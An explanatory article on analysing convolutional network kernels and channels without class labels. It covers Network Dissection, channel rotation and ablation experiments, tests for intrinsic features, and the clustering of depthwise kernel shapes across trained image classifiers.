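# Analysing convolution kernels without class labels

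## Kernels, channels and the places where labels enter

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images whose behaviour depends on a large number of weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network many images, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Many of the weights are in kernels (also called filters), small grids of numbers that the network slides over an image. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, so anyone who wants to know what a particular kernel does must work it out after training.

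Researchers usually rely on labels to find out what a part of a network detects. A class label is the category that somebody assigned to a whole image, such as "tabby cat". A concept annotation is a person's record of which pixels or images show a named part, material, colour or object. If some part of a network responds strongly to images labelled "tabby cat" and weakly to all others, researchers describe it as a cat detector. Such a description can only use words already in the list of labels, so a part that responds to something nobody annotated gets either no description or the nearest available word.

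Label-free analysis does not use class labels or concept annotations, even if the network was trained with them. This removes the fixed vocabulary, but also the obvious way to check the results. A pattern it finds may come from the network, the images, the method, or the person interpreting the result.

### What a kernel computes

A 3×3 kernel in which every row is (−1, 0, 1) measures how much brightness rises from left to right across a 3×3 patch of a grey image. To apply it, we multiply each number in the kernel by the pixel in the same position and add up the nine products. With 0 for dark and 1 for bright, a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1) gives 3, because each row contributes (−1×0) + (0×0) + (1×1) = 1. The mirror-image patch, with rows (1, 0, 0), gives −3. A uniform patch gives 0, however bright it is, because the left and right columns cancel. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because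 the pixels within each row are equal.

Sliding the kernel over a 6×6 image in which every row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 produces a 4×4 grid, because the kernel fits in four positions across and four down. Each row of the grid is 0, 3, 3, 0, which shows where the vertical edge lies. This output grid is called a channel, or feature map, and each number in it is an activation. In practice, a layer also adds a constant and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

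The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this design from the assumptions that a patch should produce the same response wherever it lies in the image, and that the response at one position should depend only on nearby pixels. The book also notes that the name "convolution" is slightly wrong, because the networks compute cross-correlation, whereas mathematical convolution first flips the kernel horizontally and vertically. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that this makes no difference for learned kernels, since training would arrive at the flipped grid.

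A colour image already has three channels (red, green, blue), and deeper layers can have hundreds. An ordinary convolutional layer combines them like this:

Y_i = Σ_j K_ij * X_j

Here X_j is the j-th input channel, Y_i is the i-th output channel, K_ij is the kernel that connects them, and * is the sliding operation. Each output channel has a separate kernel for every input channel, and the layer adds the results position by position. A layer with 96 input channels and 96 output channels therefore has 9,216 kernels. If two input channels carry similar maps, an edge kernel on one and the opposite kernel on the other can cancel out, so a picture of a single K_ij may show little about what Y_i responds to.

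A depthwise layer drops the sum. In the notation of Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, it is the case where K_ij = 0 whenever i and j differ, which leaves

Y_i = K_ii * X_i

and so gives each channel one kernel of its own. The mixing of channels happens in a separate pointwise step, which at every position takes weighted sums of the channels and ignores the neighbouring positions. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, give the weight counts for kernels of width k and C channels in and out: k²C² for an ordinary layer, and k²C + C² for the depthwise and pointwise steps together. With k = 7 and C = 96 that is 451,584 against 13,920. The saving is why engineers adopted the design. For analysis, the attraction is that the depthwise kernels do all the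 spatial work, so 96 small grids hold everything the layer does with the arrangement of pixels in space.

### Weights, activations and directions

A researcher can study the kernel weights directly, without any images, and the weights are the same at every inspection. But only first-layer kernels act on pixels. The (−1, 0, 1) kernel in a tenth layer measures a left-to-right rise in whatever its input channel responds to, and a researcher can't tell what that is from the kernel's weights alone. The overall size of the weights also carries little information. Lindeberg and colleagues set it aside because later weights can compensate for it, and they treat the spatial shape as the essential part.

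To learn what a channel responds to, one has to run images through the network and record the channel's activations. Researchers call these images probe data. The activations reflect every earlier layer as well as the channel's own kernels, which is an advantage, but they also depend on the choice of images. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives a simple case. Suppose the images that activate a channel most strongly all show a dog with a tennis ball. Nothing in those images settles whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. (The chapter also warns that "unit" can mean a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer. In work on convolutional networks it usually means a channel.)

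The remaining object of study is a direction. At one image position, a layer with C channels produces C activations, which form a point in a C-dimensional space. A direction is a list of C weights, and its response is the weighted sum of the activations. A single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 for that channel and 0 for all others.

A made-up layer with two channels shows why directions matter. Fur produces the activations (2, 1) and wheels produce (1, 2). Both channels respond to both things, so neither channel alone shows that the layer separates them. The direction (2, −1) does show it, because it gives 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 for fur and 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 for wheels. The direction (−1, 2) gives 0 for fur and 3 for wheels.

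Both channels in that example are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a real channel of this kind in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The channel activates strongly for images of digital clocks and images of cauliflowers. A channel can also respond to several classes without being polysemantic. For example, one that is active for many breeds of dog may be responding to one thing that the breeds share.

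There are two common explanations for polysemantic channels. The network may encode features along directions that do not line up with its channels, as in the fur-and-wheels example, or it may encode more features than it has channels, so that features have to share them, which is called superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that deals mostly with language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that observing polysemantic units does not by itself establish superposition. They also describe the concepts such units respond to as appearing unrelated "from a human perspective". Calling clocks and cauliflowers unrelated applies a standard from outside the network. Hesse and colleagues replace part of that judgement with a measurement. They compare which channels of the previous layer contribute to the channel's response to each, and count the channel as polysemantic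 if the two patterns differ enough. They still use class labels to sort the images into clocks and cauliflowers.

Choosing channels is still not arbitrary. Where a nonlinear function acts on each channel separately, the channels have a role in the computation that other directions lack. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Other directions are also harder to search, because there are infinitely many. One way to find candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions of which only a few are active at a time.

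### Four places where labels can enter

"Without labels" can mean different things, because a study can use labels to train the network, to choose the probe data, to find the features, or to name or score those features.

A classifier's training compares its output with the class label of each image, so labels have influenced every kernel before any analysis starts. Other kinds of training use no labels. Labels also enter the probe data when a researcher selects images by class. Discarding the labels afterwards does not undo the selection, because a collection built around object classes will still contain many objects.

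Labels are sometimes part of the calculation in the finding step. One established technique requires a set of images that contain a concept and a set that do not. It fits a boundary between the two sets and takes the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the network's representation of the concept. Other methods, such as grouping kernels by the similarity of their weights, use no labels. Naming and scoring come last, when a researcher compares a finished feature with annotations or measures how well it predicts classes.

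Work on the kernels that Lindeberg and colleagues model uses class labels at some stages but not others. An earlier team grouped trained depthwise kernels by clustering, which puts similar grids together and needs neither labels nor probe images. But the network in the modelling work was trained on labelled images from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into object classes. When Lindeberg and colleagues replace the learned kernels with idealised ones, they also judge the replacement by classification accuracy on ImageNet.

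Labels can also enter after a label-free step. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes a network whose features form without labels. One of its evaluations then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. Computing those averages requires labels, so the paper calls this step "not strictly label-free". A more everyday case is a plot in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) of a network's features for images of cats and automobiles. The plot uses t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page by similarity without using labels. The points are then coloured by their true classes, and a reader needs those colours to see two groups and know what they are.

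| | Training | Probe data | Finding | Naming or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel grouping, with the idealised kernels of Lindeberg and colleagues | Class labels | None needed | No labels | Classification accuracy |
| *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* | No labels | Images from labelled collections | No labels | Class averages |
| t-SNE plot in *Introduction to Computer Vision* | Class labels | Images of two chosen classes | No labels | Colours and a score by class |

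The last column is the hardest to clear of labels. Even measures for judging a network's features without labels tend to be validated with labels. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026), for example, assesses such measures by how well they predict accuracy on labelled tasks. This is reasonable, but it shows only how well the measures track the distinctions that the labels record.

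### When a feature is intrinsic

A feature is intrinsic if it belongs to the trained network, and not to the probe data, the method or the reader. That is easy to claim for anything an analysis turns up, so the word needs tests. Four of them do most of the work:

1. The feature survives a change of probe data.
2. It survives a rerun of the method.
3. It differs from what a random control gives.
4. Changing it changes what the network does.

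New probe images that show dogs without tennis balls and tennis balls without dogs can separate the two. A description that depended on the old images will fail on the new ones. An analysis of kernel weights passes this test automatically because it uses no images, so passing is weak evidence in its favour.

Rerunning the method matters because many methods start from random numbers and can produce different results. Barez and colleagues suggest running an analysis several times with different random seeds, measuring the similarity of the feature sets from each pair of runs, and averaging over the pairs. Because the network stays fixed, any change in the features comes from the method.

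A random control repeats the analysis on an untrained network, or with random directions in place of the ones the method found. The t-SNE plot in *Introduction to Computer Vision* shows why this is useful. With features from the trained network, a point's nearest neighbour in the plot belongs to the same class 78% of the time. An untrained network with random weights reaches about 62%, and guessing would give 50% because the two classes are equally common. So about 12 of the trained network's 28 points above chance were there before any learning, presumably because cats and automobiles differ in simple ways that even random kernels preserve.

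An intervention is the only one of the four tests that shows whether the network uses a feature. An analyst may easily extract information from a layer's activations that later layers don't use, so researchers remove or replace the feature and measure how the output changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. They recommend comparing this with the removal of random parts of the same size, since damage almost anywhere in a network lowers its performance. Scoring by accuracy requires class labels, but researchers can avoid them by measuring how far the outputs move from the network's own outputs before the change.

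These tests more often give a degree than a yes or no, and the choice of cut-off is partly a matter of convention. Naming a feature takes separate evidence, because a feature could pass all four tests and still be given the wrong name. It could also pass them when nobody has a word for it, since the survey's definition doesn't require a concept inside a network to have a natural human description.

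A property intrinsic to one network may not be common to all networks, because a second network trained from a new random start may learn different features. Rerunning a method on the same weights tests the method, but doesn't show whether other networks share the property. Channels in two networks can't be matched by number, because their order is arbitrary. Swapping two channels, along with the weights that produce them and the weights applied to them, leaves the network's output unchanged, so channel 12 in one network has no particular correspondence to channel 12 in another.

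In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separate networks arrive at similar algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, possibly in different encodings, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They find less support for the strong form. Researchers can look for similarities in the networks' responses to images or in their weights, and *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) argues that the most fundamental answer has to come from the weights. Either way, a feature that exists in only one network can pass all four tests, while a pattern that appears in every trained network can fail if untrained networks show it too.

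## Network Dissection: matching channels to annotated concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names channels by comparing where each one is active in images with where people have marked particular concepts. It uses these annotations both to find what a channel responds to and to score the result, which makes it the natural baseline for label-free analysis. The paper also uses the method to test whether a single channel is worth naming.

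### From activations to a name

For the annotations, Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The paper gives a total of 1,197 concepts, which is less than the sum of these figures. Most annotations mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program assigned the colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

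The procedure takes one channel at a time. It runs every Broden image through the trained network, records the channel's activations at all positions, and finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed. The channel's map is coarser than the image, so the next step enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form a mask, M_k(x), for image x. The pixels that people annotated with concept c form a second mask, L_c(x). The score is the overlap between the two, called intersection over union (IoU):

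IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here |·| counts pixels, and the sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as c. A channel counts as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the channel is named after the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a channel's masks cover 5,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 8,000, with 1,000 pixels in both. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.083 and the channel counts as a lamp detector. If ceilings cover 40,000 pixels and share 1,500 with the channel, the IoU is 1,500 / 43,500, or about 0.034. This is too low for a match, even though more of the channel's active area lies on ceilings than on lamps. The cut-off is also lenient, since four fifths of this lamp detector's active area is not on lamps.

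The activation threshold affects which names are possible, because IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If a channel's masks cover 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them cannot reach 0.04, even if every active pixel lies on it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, and found that looser ones moved the names towards colours, textures and large regions. At a loose threshold, a channel for paintings and a channel for horses were both named "brown". They prefer the tight threshold because it brings out finer distinctions, but a channel's name still depends partly on the threshold chosen.

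To check the method's names, human raters looked at 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection, compared with 91% of the human-written ones in a second round. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's names and 82% of the human-written ones, a wider gap because Broden has few good words for the simple patterns there. Some disagreements were about the kind of word to use, as when people wrote "windows" and the method's label was "chequered".

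### How many concepts the channels match

The usual summary for a layer is the number of distinct concepts its channels match, so ten lamp channels count once. By this measure, Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. Networks trained without labels matched many textures but few objects. Match quality varies widely. Among the examples Bau and colleagues illustrate, a train channel in ResNet-152 scores 0.293 and a house channel in VGG-16 scores 0.070.

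Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted the concepts matched by channels in a VGG-16 network trained to sort images into 365 scene categories. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, or 93 concepts in total. Two layers earlier, the channels match 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

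These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2017. The later study marks the top 1% of activations and takes its concept masks from a neural network trained to divide images into labelled regions, instead of from human annotators. That network makes many mistakes (its average IoU on objects is 23.4%), so a channel can score badly because the reference mask is wrong.

A layer with more channels also has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, it matched more concepts at about the same classification accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not significantly increase the number of concepts matched.

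### Mixing the channels

With over a thousand concepts available, perhaps any direction in a layer's activation space would match one of them. There would then be no special reason to name single channels rather than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they found no difference in interpretability between single high-level channels and random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation replaces every channel with a weighted sum of all the channels, while preserving the distances between activation vectors. Suppose a layer has one channel that responds only to fur and another that responds only to wheels, so fur produces (1, 0) and wheels produce (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second new channel responds equally to fur and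 wheels. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original activations.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256-dimensional activations and repeated the matching. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

Classification accuracy need not change at all. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector and g is the rest of the network, a modified version g′ can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

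g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The outputs are identical for every image by construction, so Zhou and colleagues also checked whether later layers could learn from rotated activations. They took an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the three layers after them. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. They also repeated the matching under ten random rotations each for a scene network and an object network. The number of matches fell in both networks, but it fell further in the scene network, which had more matches to begin with.

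A network can classify equally well whether or not its channels match nameable things, yet ordinary training tends to produce channels that do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributes this to the privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with the channels but doesn't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) offers a similar explanation. The effect can be weak. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of matched concepts, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

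The rotation experiment compares channels only with random directions, so a method that searches for directions could still find better ones. It also judges directions by their agreement with Broden's annotations. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) provides evidence without concept annotations by comparing the responses of neurons in different networks. The networks' coordinate axes aligned more closely than chance would produce across different random starts, two architectures and two image collections. Both results support starting with single channels, but many features could still be spread over several channels, since the alignment is only known to be above chance.

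The unchanged accuracy can also be read as evidence that individual channels carry little information. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) argues that if a representation can be rotated without affecting accuracy, an individual neuron does not carry significant information. The retraining result fits this description, but only because the later layers could adapt. In a finished network, those layers are fixed and apply particular weights to particular channels.

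### Removing single channels

Removing a channel, known as ablation, shows how much the fixed layers depend on it. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that the channels most selective for one class were not especially important for a network's overall accuracy, and had warned that studying such channels could mislead. Their measure of class selectivity for channel i and class k is

select(i, k) = (m_k − m_other) / (m_k + m_other)

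where m_k is the channel's mean activation on images of class k and m_other is its mean on all other images. A channel that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 2/4 = 0.5.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but reached a different conclusion by looking at one class at a time. Removing a channel that responds to beds from a scene-classifying AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

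The largest of the 365 per-class drops is partly luck, since each class had only 200 test images. Comparing it with the largest drop from removing a random direction helps, because luck inflates both. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations, removed one coordinate and rotated back, and found that the largest drop was usually smaller than when they removed a real channel. Removing a more selective channel also tended to cause a larger worst-class drop.

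Removing several channels at once has a much larger effect. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues measured how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes, a test where guessing would score 50%. Removing the four most important channels, which match snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

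Channels therefore do better on the intervention test than on overall accuracy alone. But every step of the test uses class labels, from ranking the channels to measuring the damage.

### The case for leaving labels out

One reason to study channels independently of labels is that label names play no part in the forward pass, the computation from image to output. Renaming "ski resort" to "category 310" would not change any activation. Channels can also match concepts that have no training label. The VGG-16 network had labels such as "airfield" and "runway" but none for airplanes, yet one of its channels became an airplane detector. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, a simple threshold on that channel separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

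The way the labels group the training images matters, even if their names may not. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 117 changed their best-matching concept, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. An analyst who ignored the training labels would have trouble explaining these changes. However, comparing only the concept names before and after seems to exaggerate how much the channels changed. The old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 of the 117 channels, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13. Only 8 channels had no clear connection between the two concepts.

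Another reason to avoid labels is that Network Dissection counts a channel as uninterpretable if its fixed vocabulary has no matching word. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of Broden. For example, Zhou and colleagues note that Broden has no label for "the corner of a room", and that a channel for the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a match.

But the fixed vocabulary also lets analysts show that an interpretation is wrong. If an analyst can look at the images that activate a channel most strongly and then choose any words to describe them, almost every channel will get a description. With annotations, the analyst can test the claim "this channel detects airplanes" on images nobody consulted when choosing the name. Analysts can also add missing concepts to the vocabulary, and the 2020 study already scored channels against 1,825 concepts.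 These are strong reasons to keep annotations for testing, but weaker reasons to use them for finding features, because an analyst can find a pattern without labels and then annotate new images for it.

The choice of annotated dataset also matters. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to the same ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. Of the 123 channels labelled with both, 60 received very different names. Some of the paper's examples follow, with the IoU in brackets.

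| Channel | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | tv (0.086) |

Polysemantic channels could account for some of this, but the concept from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the mix of images is responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The problem also affects the directions that analysts fit to annotated concepts. Most of these directions predicted their concept well, but for 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

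Much of this objection applies to any method that uses probe data, with or without labels. If a collection contains few dogs, few dogs will appear among a channel's most activating images, whether or not anyone labels them. Only an analysis of the weights avoids the problem entirely. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude only that probe images should resemble the training images, and they tested Network Dissection on just one classifier. Labels also add a separate difficulty, because the two datasets can have different labels for the same images. For example, "runway" and "airplane" may well be two labels for one feature.

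Finally, different classes share features. The bed channel matters to both youth hostels and bedrooms, and one GoogLeNet channel responds to both horses and dogs. In VGG-16, the channels that were important to many classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none. Describing a channel by the class it responds to most strongly would leave out the other classes. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, also note that the concepts mixed together in a channel often span several labels, which makes the channel harder to understand.

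To explain why a network classified a photograph as a ski resort, for example, researchers still have to measure what affects the ski-resort output. The ablation studies also found their clearest effects only after separating the classes. Farvardin and Chapman design a network in which class descriptions of last-layer channels are correct. They give each class its own block of these channels and average the block to calculate the class score. Ordinary networks lack this arrangement, so a class description is one of several ways to summarise what a channel does.

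Annotated concepts may also explain a class less well than they seem to. In another experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues examined an explanation of "bathroom" based on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. Each of these concepts was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself, which casts doubt on the idea that the network recognises them before it recognises the room. The named concepts also didn't help people much. Participants guessing which of four classes a network had predicted were right 64.8% of the time with explanations built from eight named concepts and 60.0% of the time with only example images, with wide variation in both groups.

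Together these arguments favour finding features without labels and using labels afterwards to test specific claims. They give little support to abandoning labels altogether.

### Names from image-text models

Image-text models learn from pictures paired with written descriptions, and can score how well a phrase fits an image. Researchers can use them to name a channel without pixel annotations, by showing the model the images that activate the channel most and choosing the phrase that fits those images better than it fits others. The vocabulary can include "the corner of a room" as easily as "chair", and adding a phrase takes almost no work. *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026), a thesis on computer vision models, first analyses the relationships among neurons and then presents a method for giving them textual labels.

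Using an image-text model removes the need for annotators, but the method still depends on labels in a broader sense, because people wrote the descriptions that trained the model. Features that people seldom mention will be hard for it to name. The result still depends on the probe images, and the image-text model's errors can be mistaken for properties of the network being analysed, as with the segmentation network in the 2020 study. Even a fluent phrase needs to be tested on new images and by intervention, just as a word from Broden does.

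## Sorting depthwise kernels by shape alone

The weights alone don't show what a deeper kernel's inputs represent, so studies that use only weights examine which spatial patterns trained kernels contain and whether different networks learn the same ones.

### A census of ordinary kernels

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) contains 1,464,797,156 kernels, all 3×3, from ordinary convolutional layers in 647 publicly available networks. The networks perform 11 kinds of task, including classification, segmentation and image generation. Their training images come from 71 datasets, which Gavrikov and Keuper sorted into 16 visual categories such as natural scenes, medical scans and astronomy. More than half of the networks (355) are ImageNet classifiers.

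To compare shapes rather than sizes, they divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds nine basic 3×3 patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among the kernels each one explains. Every kernel is the average kernel plus a weighted sum of these nine patterns. For any group of kernels, a histogram shows how the weights on one pattern are distributed, and the difference between two groups P and Q is

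D(P‖Q) = Σ_i â_i · [KL(P_i‖Q_i) + KL(Q_i‖P_i)]

P_i and Q_i are the two histograms for pattern i, and â_i is the share of variation that the pattern explains. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 for identical histograms. With two-bin histograms and natural logarithms, the bracket is about 0.04 for (0.5, 0.5) against (0.6, 0.4), and about 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5) against (0.9, 0.1).

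Most groups had similar kernels. Classification, segmentation and object-detection networks differed little, as expected, because segmentation and detection networks usually contain a classifier's layers. The subject of the training images also made little difference. Networks of the same family and task hardly differed. When Gavrikov and Keuper retrained networks from new random starts, D stayed below 0.00053 for a small ResNet but reached 0.026 for MobileNetV2. The clearest outliers were discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones and whose kernels looked close to random. Among classifiers, the largest differences were in the first and last layers.

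D compares one pattern at a time, so it can miss differences in how patterns combine within a kernel. It also doesn't account for which channels a kernel connects, and two networks with the same kernels connected differently could compute different things.

The collection also contains many kernels that do little or no useful work. Gavrikov and Keuper call these degenerate and describe three kinds: kernels with all weights near zero, kernels that nearly duplicate others, and kernels that look random because training never shaped them. They measure the first kind as the share of a layer's kernels in which every weight is close to zero. For the other two they use the entropy of the explained variation,

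H = −Σ_i â_i log₁₀ â_i

If a single pattern explains all the variation in a layer, H is 0 and the kernels are rescaled copies of one another. If all nine patterns explain equal shares, H is log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95. Large layers of random kernels come close to this value.

Over all layers, H averaged 0.69 and 12% of kernels were near zero. More than half of the layers had almost no near-zero kernels, but in about one layer in ten, most kernels were near zero. Large networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, had many near-zero kernels, and H approached 0 in their deeper layers. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had almost no near-zero kernels in the deeper layers, and their kernels were more varied.

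Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the differences between networks to degenerate layers rather than to new shapes. Medical networks, for instance, stood out mainly because of their near-zero kernels. The evidence is incomplete. Removing the degenerate layers from the comparison revealed no clear relationship, perhaps because the cut-offs for calling a layer degenerate are hard to justify.

### Clustering depthwise kernels

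Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, first looked at random samples of kernels from networks trained on ImageNet. Ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet showed no visible structure, but depthwise kernels from MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt V2 repeated the same few patterns, even in the deepest layers.

For ordinary kernels, this was a judgement by eye, and it needs qualifying. Their average entropy H of 0.69 is well below the random level, so they have some structure as a population, even if a single kernel, which is only one term in a sum over input channels, looks like noise.

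Babaiee and colleagues gathered more than a million 5×5 depthwise kernels and more than a million 7×7 ones, and treated the two sizes separately. They subtracted each kernel's mean from its weights, then scaled the result to length 1. For example, a row of three weights (0, 1, 5) has mean 2, so centring gives (−2, −1, 3), and dividing by the length √14 gives about (−0.53, −0.27, 0.80). After these steps, two kernels that differed only in overall magnitude or by a constant offset are identical.

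Next they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the kernel from that code. Because the code is one number, the decoder can produce only a single series of shapes, which changes gradually as the code goes from 0 to 1. More numbers would have given better reconstructions, but Babaiee and colleagues preferred a series they could inspect and label.

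They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes, looked at the resulting strip of kernels, and marked ten intervals by hand. The names describe what they saw. An "on-centre" kernel has a positive centre and a negative surround, and an "off-centre" kernel is the reverse. There are cross-shaped versions of both, and kernels that resemble horizontal and vertical derivatives. Most of these shapes resemble a difference of Gaussians,

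DoG(x, y) = G₁(x, y) − G₂(x, y), with G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

or its derivatives, where G₁ and G₂ are bell-shaped curves of different widths σ. Neuroscientists have long used such functions to model the responses of cells in the visual system.

Finally, they decoded 10,000 codes and compared every trained kernel with each result by cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine similarity). A 7×7 kernel joined the cluster of its closest match if the dissimilarity was below 0.3, and a 5×5 kernel did so if it was below 0.2. The row (0, 1, 5) has a similarity of about 0.94 to the pattern (−1, 0, 1), so its dissimilarity of about 0.06 would easily count as a match.

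A limit of 0.3 allows cosine similarities as low as 0.7. For centred kernels, the square of the similarity is the share of a kernel's variation that the pattern explains, so a similarity of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, and two kernels in one cluster can look quite different. Pure noise would still rarely pass at 7×7. A kernel of that size has 48 degrees of freedom after centring, so the similarity between a random kernel and any fixed pattern has a standard deviation of 1/√48, or 0.14, and 0.7 is almost five standard deviations from zero. For 3×3 kernels the standard deviation is 0.35, and chance matches would be common. The autoencoder also fitted 3×3 kernels poorly, so Babaiee and colleagues grouped those with a simpler clustering method and found similar patterns.

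In the main comparison, the share of kernels that joined a cluster ranged from 56.64% for ConvMixer to 98.16% for a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny trained on an enlarged ImageNet. Babaiee and colleagues say that more accurate models generally had more clusterable kernels, but their figures often show the opposite within a family of networks. Among ConvNeXt V2 networks trained on standard ImageNet, accuracy rises from 83.0% in the Tiny version to 86.3% in the Huge version, while the share of kernels in clusters falls from 97.33% to 82.08%. The share also falls from 80.71% in HorNet Tiny to 68.58% in the largest HorNet.

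The boundaries between clusters depend partly on who draws them. Eleven versions of ConvNeXt V2 had one mixture of clusters and seven had another, but this difference disappeared when Babaiee and colleagues merged the cross-shaped clusters with the plain on-centre and off-centre ones.

The patterns seem to come from training. In ConvMixer they emerged gradually over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images), with on-centre kernels appearing first. Two EfficientNet-B4 networks trained from different random starts also had similar profiles of clusters across their layers. But ConvMixer's kernels showed no clear patterns after training on only ten ImageNet classes or on CIFAR-10. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that the patterns accompany a general understanding of images rather than memorisation. Both small training sets also had fewer and less varied images, so the experiment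 can't separate this explanation from the effect of having less data or less variety.

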